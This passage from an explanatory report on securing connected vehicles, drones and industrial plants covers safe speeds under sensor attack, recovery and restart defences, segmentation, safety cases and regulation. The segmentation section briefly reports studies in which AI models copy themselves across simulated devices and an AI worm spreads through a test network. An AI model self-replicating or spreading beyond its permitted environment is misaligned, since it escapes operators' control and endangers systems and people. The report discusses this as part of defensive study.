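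*v* = √(*b*²*t*² + 2*bR*) − *bt*

For the car in the example, this gives:

| Distance the trusted sensor covers | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 10 metres | 8.4 m/s (30 km/h) |
| 20 metres | 12.8 m/s (46 km/h) |
| 30 metres | 16.2 m/s (58 km/h) |
| 60 metres | 24.0 m/s (86 km/h) |

If an attacker can hide an obstacle from the main perception system at any distance, but a trusted sensor always detects it at 30 metres, a car limited to 16 metres per second can still stop in time, even if nobody detects the attack. The limit has to be in force before the attack, so it makes journeys slower every day.

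A car could also drive faster in normal conditions and apply the lower limit when a runtime check raises an alarm, but this would protect it only against attacks that the check detects. False alarms would do less harm than if they triggered an emergency stop, because an attacker who caused one would only slow the car from 20 to 16 metres per second.

### Recovering the true state

Even a slow machine needs an estimate of its position. Once a check has found that a sensor is giving false readings, software can estimate the correct values from the other sensors. Mertoguno and colleagues explain that a drone can use position data to help replace a faulty motion sensor, and can use its motion sensors to track its position for a while without GPS. They prefer this to adding a spare sensor of the same type, because an acoustic attack on one motion sensor will probably affect the spare too.

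The recovery software must not start from data the attacker has corrupted. In the tank example used for the runtime checks, the flow balance revealed the attack after about eight minutes. By then, the water had risen 4 cm but the reported level had risen only 0.8 cm. Software that continued from the last reported level would start with an error of 3.2 cm.

It should instead start from a level recorded before the attack and add the net inflow since then. If the flow meters are accurate to 1%, the error over eight minutes is at most about 0.2 cm. Operators may not know exactly when the attack began, but going back a full hour would still limit the error to 1.5 cm. The plant has to keep its records for longer than an attack can go undetected, and the attacker must not control the flow meters.

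A vehicle usually has less time. With the small acceleration error used earlier, a car that rejects its GPS data would misjudge its position by half a metre after ten seconds. It can stop from 20 m/s in less than seven seconds by braking gently at 3 m/s². The car can therefore use its position estimate to stop in its lane, but not to continue the journey, because the error keeps growing.

Researchers have also tried recovery without first identifying the false sensor. Mertoguno and colleagues describe a neural network that continuously adjusts a drone's motor commands, though only slightly when everything is normal. Its developers trained it in simulation, then used it on real drones, which recovered from faults in their sensors and motors. However, the simulated attacks replaced readings or commands with random numbers, so the result is little evidence that the network can handle false data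 that an attacker has chosen carefully.

### Restarting while the machine coasts

Restarting a controller from a clean copy of its software can remove an attacker who has taken it over. The machine lacks proper control during the restart, but its inertia keeps it from straying far if the restart is quick. A hovering drone whose motors stopped would fall about 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second, but nearly 5 metres in a full second.

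Mertoguno and colleagues advocate BFT++, which extends the redundancy many safety-critical systems already have. In one version, three controllers run the same program, but each copy has its instructions arranged differently in memory. An attacker's message that takes over one copy will therefore almost certainly crash another. The third copy receives every message slightly late. When a crash reveals the attack, the system deletes the messages the third copy has not yet read, puts that copy in charge and restarts the others.

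The timing has to satisfy

crash time ≤ *D* × cycle time ≤ tolerable loss of control − recovery time

where *D* is the third copy's delay, counted in control cycles. The left-hand condition ensures that the crash happens before the malicious message reaches the third copy. The right-hand one ensures that control returns before the machine becomes unsafe.

Suppose a controller runs 100 cycles a second, so each takes 10 milliseconds. If the machine can manage without control for 50 milliseconds and recovery takes 20, the delay can be at most 30 milliseconds, or three cycles. In a similar example in *Security, Resilience and Artificial Intelligence in Cyber Physical Systems*, Mertoguno assumes a processor that runs at a billion steps a second, and so completes ten million steps in each cycle. He expects a delay of one cycle to be enough in many cases.

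MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, tested the idea on a vacuum gripper controlled by three PLCs, to see whether a backup could take over before the gripper lost its hold. According to Mertoguno, the gripper kept working through repeated simulated attacks and the other PLCs recovered, but his slides do not give the switching times. The gripper is also an easier case than an unstable drone, because it can hold on for a moment by itself.

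YOLO ("You Only Live Once") is a cheaper method that needs only one controller. It restarts the controller at regular intervals from memory that an attacker cannot change, and rearranges the program each time. An attacker who gets in keeps control for at most one interval and then has to break in again, probably by a different route. Mertoguno and colleagues report that its developers have shown that it is practical for a car's engine controller and a drone.

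Neither method corrects false sensor data. If all three copies in BFT++ receive the same false tank level, they will all calculate the same wrong command without crashing. After restarting, a car will still see the sticker on the sign. Restarting may erase a false track or a fake sign from the car's memory, but it will also erase correct data. BFT++ is also not designed to stop someone who reprograms the controllers through the engineers' workstation, as the Triton attackers did.

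Attackers can exploit the recovery process here too. If they send malicious messages fast enough, the controllers may spend so much time restarting that inertia can no longer keep the system steady while they are down. Mertoguno and colleagues propose a filter that blocks any message that has already caused a crash, but an attacker who could vary the message might get past it.

### Limiting what one machine can do to others

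In a connected system, engineers also have to stop one compromised machine from affecting the rest. Segmentation divides a network into zones and allows only approved communication between them. If 100 machines share a network without internal barriers, an attacker who takes over one can try to attack the other 99. If the same machines are split into ten zones of ten, the attacker can directly reach only the other nine in that zone, plus any machines accessible through approved connections.

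Self-spreading attacks make this more important. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to another. In Tom's Guide's *A cyber compromise could potentially translate into unsafe physical behavior* (October 2026), an executive at Upstream, a vehicle-security company, said that AI worms could threaten cars and drones. The executive based this on research by Anthropic and added that nobody had demonstrated an AI worm in the real world.

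*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) suggests that small models may be only months from being able to copy themselves between household devices. The main spreading test used eight simulated Android devices with a deliberately unprotected connection. A large model, GLM-5.2, installed a much smaller model on all eight in four of five trials. The research did not test cars or drones. As Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out, GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server, so the test did not show a small model spreading by itself. An outside academic quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) said that nobody had independently verified the work, though he found it consistent with similar recent studies.

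In one of those studies, a team led by Nicolas Papernot at the University of Toronto built a prototype AI worm that spread to about 62% of a simulated company network of 33 machines in a week (Page, 2026, *You can't patch your way out of it*). Papernot explains in The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* that older worms relied on a fixed set of flaws, so repairing the flaws stopped them. An AI worm can look for a different weakness in each device, including a reused password.

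These results show that AI can help an attack adapt as it spreads through a test network, but they are not evidence that such an attack can take over a car. They still strengthen the case for segmentation, because blocking a connection protects the machine behind it, whatever that machine's weaknesses, as long as the barrier itself is secure. Mertoguno and colleagues warn against relying on segmentation alone, because some attacks have started inside a machine's local network and spread along the wiring between its controllers.

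Machines need limits on the commands they accept from each other. Mertoguno and colleagues suggest a list of permitted commands for each operating mode. A ship under way would reject a command to drop anchor, and its controllers would accept new software only in maintenance mode. They note that cars are becoming less restrictive, since manufacturers can start an update without the owner's knowledge.

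A useful rule for vehicles that share sensor data would be that messages from other vehicles can slow a car down but never make it drive faster than its own sensors justify. An attacker who erased a car from the shared data could then no longer make the victim speed up, although one who added fake cars could still slow it down. The rule would lose some of the benefit of sharing, because a car could not drive faster based on another car's clear view of the road.

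It would also make losing the connection less dangerous. Suppose a car's own sensors cover 30 metres, but shared data extend its view to 60 metres and it drives at 24 metres per second. If an attacker jams the connection, the car has to slow to 16.2 metres per second. Braking at a comfortable 2 m/s² takes about four seconds, during which the car is moving too fast to stop within the 30 metres its sensors cover. A car that never exceeded the lower speed would not have to slow down when it lost the connection.

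Plants must also be able to run without the network, partly because operators may disconnect a zone to stop an attack from spreading. If a water tank's controller kept the inlet open at its last setting after losing the network, the tank could overflow. A float switch beside the tank can close the inlet without any message from the control room. Closing the inlet is safe for as long as customers can manage on the water already in the tank.

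## How can anyone show that a connected system is protected well enough?

A company that puts a connected car or a machine-learned plant controller into service has to convince a regulator, or its own managers, that the defences are good enough. It can point to a long record of safe operation as evidence about accidents, but that record is much weaker evidence about attacks.

### What a clean record is worth

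Suppose a fault makes one car in a million brake dangerously on any given day. A fleet of a million cars will have about one such event a day, or 1,095 in three years, and engineers will probably notice within weeks. An attacker who finds a weakness with the same effect can keep it secret for three years and then use it on 1,095 cars in one morning. Both cases have the same average rate over the three years, but in the second the fleet's record shows no such events until the morning of the attack.

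The attacker also chooses the conditions of the attack. Suppose a defence against false data fails only where no honest vehicle has a clear view, and cars spend 1% of their time in such places. An attacker can wait in one of those places.

*Cyber resilience of connected and autonomous transportation systems (Phase I)* (Noruzoliaee and Nazari, 2025) contrasts attacks with natural hazards. Floods and storms follow fairly stable patterns, so engineers can estimate the risk from past records. Attackers adapt, and some use weaknesses that nobody else knows about.

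Tests can still measure how often a particular kind of attack succeeds. If 300 independent attempts all fail, engineers can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1%. But that figure applies only to attempts like the ones in the test, and it doesn't measure how often anyone will try. The company therefore has to state which attacks its evidence covers and argue that those are the ones that matter.

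### An argument with its doubts attached

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), working for Britain's defence research laboratory, wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems with learned components.

Their method has three elements: claims, which are statements about the system; evidence, which consists of facts such as test results; and arguments, which explain why the evidence supports the claims. The claim "The system is acceptably safe" is too vague to test, so engineers divide it into smaller claims until evidence can support or refute each one directly. Each time they divide a claim, they add a side claim that explains why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one.

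The templates also split the main claim into two parts, that the system meets its safety requirements when it enters service and that it continues to meet them as the system and its surroundings change.

A system that may be attacked needs a threat model, because no system is safe against an attacker who can do anything. Bloomfield and colleagues expect a vehicle to be reasonably resilient against hostile people, but they leave users of their templates to analyse particular threats.

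They also ask engineers to record defeaters, which are reasons a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a test in which the car hit the obstacle. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim.

PoseGuard, the defence against small false shifts in a car's position, shows why undercutting defeaters matter. It detected the attack in all 22 closed-loop runs, but that result is still compatible with missing up to about 13% of such attacks because there were so few runs. The attacker in those runs also exaggerated the false data, which made the attack easier to detect. A safety case that cites the runs should list both limitations as undercutting defeaters.

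### One claim, worked down to its evidence

Take the claim "the vehicle stops for an obstacle although one connected vehicle sends false data". It first needs to be more precise. The car used earlier has a trusted LiDAR that covers 30 metres, reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s². Its designers also let shared data slow the car but never speed it up. The claim becomes:

*At up to 16 metres per second on a dry road, the car stops before it reaches a stationary obstacle in its path, whatever data one other vehicle sends.*

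In the threat model, the attacker controls one legitimate vehicle with valid keys, knows all the car's software and can send any message at any time. The attacker cannot interfere with the car's own sensors or alter its programs. The claim then divides into four parts:

| Smaller claim | Evidence needed | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data can never raise the car's speed or cancel braking | A proof about the program that limits speed, and a check of every route from shared data to the brakes | Shared data may enter the tracker and move an object that the car's own sensors found |
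| The LiDAR detects the obstacle at 30 metres | About 3,000 independent trials without a miss, to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 | The trials may leave out dark, low or oddly shaped obstacles |
| Braking starts within half a second | Timing measurements under the heaviest possible message traffic | The attacker may flood the car with messages and slow its computer |
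| The brakes achieve 6 m/s² | Brake tests with worn tyres and pads | The car may fail to recognise a wet road |

The first doubt is serious because the half-metre attack worked this way. If the emergency braking program uses only the car's own LiDAR, engineers can answer the doubt by checking the program's inputs and repeating the attack in a closed-loop test. If it uses the combined track, the first claim is false as written.

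The third doubt shows how little margin there is. The car needs

16 × 0.5 + 16² / (2 × 6) = 8 + 21.3 = 29.3 metres

which leaves 0.7 metres to spare. A delay of another 0.2 seconds adds 3.2 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at about 20 km/h. Engineers could give the braking program its own processor, or lower the top speed to 15 metres per second.

The side claim, that these four parts are enough, is wrong. A false obstacle could make the car swerve, and the new path might contain a real obstacle only 15 metres away. The case needs a fifth claim, such as that the car only steers into space its own sensors have found to be clear.

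Once these doubts are resolved, the number of dishonest vehicles matters little, because no amount of shared data can make the car go faster. A car that relied on a majority of its neighbours would also need evidence about how many of them an attacker could control or impersonate. With either design, false data could still make the car stop needlessly.

The evidence also has to be trustworthy. For example, the trials must have used the same software that the car will run, and the record must include the failed runs. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that checking evidence with more evidence can go on without end, and suggest putting the checks common to the whole case under one separate claim.

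### When someone publishes a new attack

Suppose a carmaker's safety case from 2025 relied on shared occupancy maps to expose false data. The half-metre attack, published in 2026, is a new defeater, because those maps miss most such attacks. The carmaker would have to reopen the claim and, until it had an answer, could stop its cars from using shared data about nearby vehicles.

In an earlier project on self-driving cars, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) recommended this kind of revision. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, they advise companies to review their hazard analysis periodically, after any update to a safety-related component, and whenever new information about threats appears. These reviews could be frequent. Berghoff and colleagues observed in 2020 that attackers who adapt may be able to get round any single published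 defence for learned components, and concluded that developers have to combine several.

A safety case can also be persuasive and wrong. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. One remedy in the templates is a counter-case, in which someone tries to refute the claim.

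There is little evidence so far that safety cases make systems more secure against attack. Bloomfield and colleagues discussed their templates with experts at two workshops before publishing them, but had not yet applied them to a specific vehicle. They describe calculating overall confidence from separate doubts as a research topic, so in most cases engineers have to use their judgement.

### What the rules and standards ask for

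The main technical duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the duty of human oversight, which requires that overseers can watch for anomalies, override the system and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system, but the article does not mention adversarial inputs.

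Under Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, protective measures must, "where appropriate", address poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err (European Commission, *Article 15*). The article prescribes no test, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. It also lists redundancy as a way to achieve robustness against faults, but redundancy does not help if one false input can deceive every copy. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect their legal terms with machine-learning research.

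These duties do not apply yet. A summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into certain regulated products. AI in critical infrastructure, such as water and power supply, falls under the earlier date, according to the National Law Review. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, gives late technical standards as one reason for the changes.

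The same law narrows what counts as a safety component, which is one factor in whether a system is high-risk. According to its introduction, a system performs a safety function only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. By that test, a program sold only to cut a water company's pumping costs performs no safety function, even if an attacker could overflow a tank by deceiving it.

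Articles 14 and 15 of the AI Act do not apply directly to cars or drones. The Act lists the EU's vehicle and drone safety laws separately, and the Commission only has to take the two articles into account when it writes detailed rules under those laws. The 2026 amendment moved machinery to that list too (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). Standards for AI in machinery are not yet available, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, though manufacturers may use those adopted under the Act in the meantime. Carmakers must comply with UN Regulation No. 155, which requires them to test their security measures but lets them choose the tests.

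For industrial plants, the most specific advice comes from CISA and its partner agencies, whose guidance is voluntary. They advise operators to include adversarial inputs and data poisoning in their threat models, and to have specialists regularly attack the AI system to find weaknesses. Testing should begin on dedicated test equipment, move to realistic systems with real hardware, and only then continue in the working plant. The agencies set no pass mark. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

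Three standards cover parts of the same problem:

- ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) deals with cyber security in road vehicles. Carmakers identify threats, rate how feasible and harmful each attack would be, and compile a cybersecurity case, the counterpart of a safety case. It recommends methods such as penetration testing, in which testers try to break in, and fuzzing, in which they send random or malformed data. Adversarial inputs are usually well formed, so fuzzing is unlikely to find them.
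- ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) deals with the safety of AI in road vehicles and asks for an argument much like a safety case. Its published scope covers inadequate outputs, design errors and random hardware faults, and does not mention attackers.
- IEC 62443 is a series of standards for industrial control systems. It defines four security levels, from protection against casual misuse up to protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources. One part requires suppliers to carry out penetration tests on their products, but the core parts predate most concern about learned components.

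| Rule or standard | Names adversarial inputs? | Prescribes a test against them? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes | No |
| CISA guidance | Yes | Advises attack testing, with no pass mark |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | No | No, only general security tests |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Not in its published scope | No fixed test |
| IEC 62443 | No | No, only general security tests |

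A carmaker could therefore follow one standard for attackers and another for learned components without ever testing an attack on a learned component. CISA and its partners see a similar gap in industry, finding that international AI standards mostly suit office IT.

### Nobody owns the connection

Even good tests of each product can miss a danger that arises only when the products are connected. Suppose a roadside camera sends warnings to cars over a mobile network. The camera's maker, the network operator and the carmaker each certify that their part adds no more than 0.1 seconds of delay, but nobody certifies the total. An attacker can delay the data by 0.1 seconds at each stage, making a warning 0.3 seconds old without any part exceeding its limit. If a car is closing on an obstacle at 20 metres per second, the obstacle is then 6 metres nearer than the warning indicates.

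The same happens with trust. The camera's maker promises that its messages carry a valid signature, but the carmaker may assume that signed messages are true. If each company published what it promises and what it assumes about the others, somebody could check that every assumption matches a promise. Here, they would find that nobody has promised that the data is true.

A plant's owner can arrange this by contract. CISA and its partners tell operators to agree with the AI manufacturer, the equipment supplier and any integrator on who is responsible for what. They also want suppliers to report signs that their AI could give improper advice or take inappropriate action. ISO/SAE 21434 likewise requires carmakers and suppliers to agree on who does which security work.

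Cars from rival makers that meet on a public road have no such contract. In a 2020 project, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend starting with the whole service, such as transport in a city, and deriving the requirements for each vehicle, sensor and computer from it. This approach would expose the missing promise about delay, but only if a regulator or another body had the authority to set requirements for every company involved.

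### Attacking the whole system

Testing a complete system can show that component tests overstate or understate the danger of an attack. In the stop-sign experiments described earlier, attacks that often fooled the detector never made a simulated car run the sign until researchers redesigned them around the car's braking distance. A test of the detector alone would have exaggerated the danger of the original attacks and given little warning of the redesigned ones.

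However, testing every combination takes a lot of work. Suppose ten carmakers and five makers of roadside equipment each have three software versions in use. That makes 30 × 15 = 450 combinations, and 300 attack runs on each would total 135,000. Every software update would add more.

Another option is to test each version once against a standard program that simulates a hostile partner by sending a range of false data. The 45 versions would need 13,500 runs, a tenth as many. This test would miss dangers specific to one pair of products, so a regulator might add full tests for the most common pairs.

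Joint exercises test the people as well. Since 2011, North American power companies and government agencies have rehearsed attacks on the grid in an exercise called GridEx, usually every two years. Participants can find out whether they know whom to call and who has the authority to disconnect equipment. The attacks are simulated and do not touch live equipment, so the exercise cannot show whether a learned monitor would notice false readings.

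### Sharing incidents

Companies that pool their records can find attacks that none of them would notice alone. Suppose ten companies each average one unexplained emergency stop a month at a certain junction, and an attacker doubles the number. Two stops would not alarm any single company, because it would have two or more in about a quarter of ordinary months. Together, the companies would have about 20 stops instead of 10, and a total that high would occur by chance in only about one month in 290. If they watched 1,000 junctions, three or four would reach that total by chance every month, so investigators would still have to check each case.

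Collecting reports can lead to action. After NHTSA investigated Autopilot, Tesla issued a recall that changed how its cars check that drivers are paying attention. But that case concerned inattentive drivers, and there seems to be no comparable evidence that sharing reports of attacks reduces harm. Other plants could learn from FireEye's public account of Triton to check the key switch on their safety controllers, but it is unclear how many did.

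It is reasonable to object that sharing detailed evidence about a system's protection could help attackers. CISA and its partners warn that network diagrams, control logic and safety information are highly valuable to attackers and remain so for a long time. They add that collecting a plant's operating data in one place can help an attacker plan more precise damage. A detailed report of a successful attack could also help others repeat it before anyone has fixed the weakness.

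Companies can get much of the benefit without sharing such details. The ten companies could find the suspicious junction by sharing only the time, place and severity of each stop, and could release technical details after a repair. Even this limited sharing may embarrass a company or expose it to lawsuits. The sharing that CISA and its partners point to is also voluntary, so companies with the worst records can stay out. Bloomfield and colleagues call information sharing a major concern in their 2020 project, and want governments to give manufacturers and operators incentives to take part in open evaluation.
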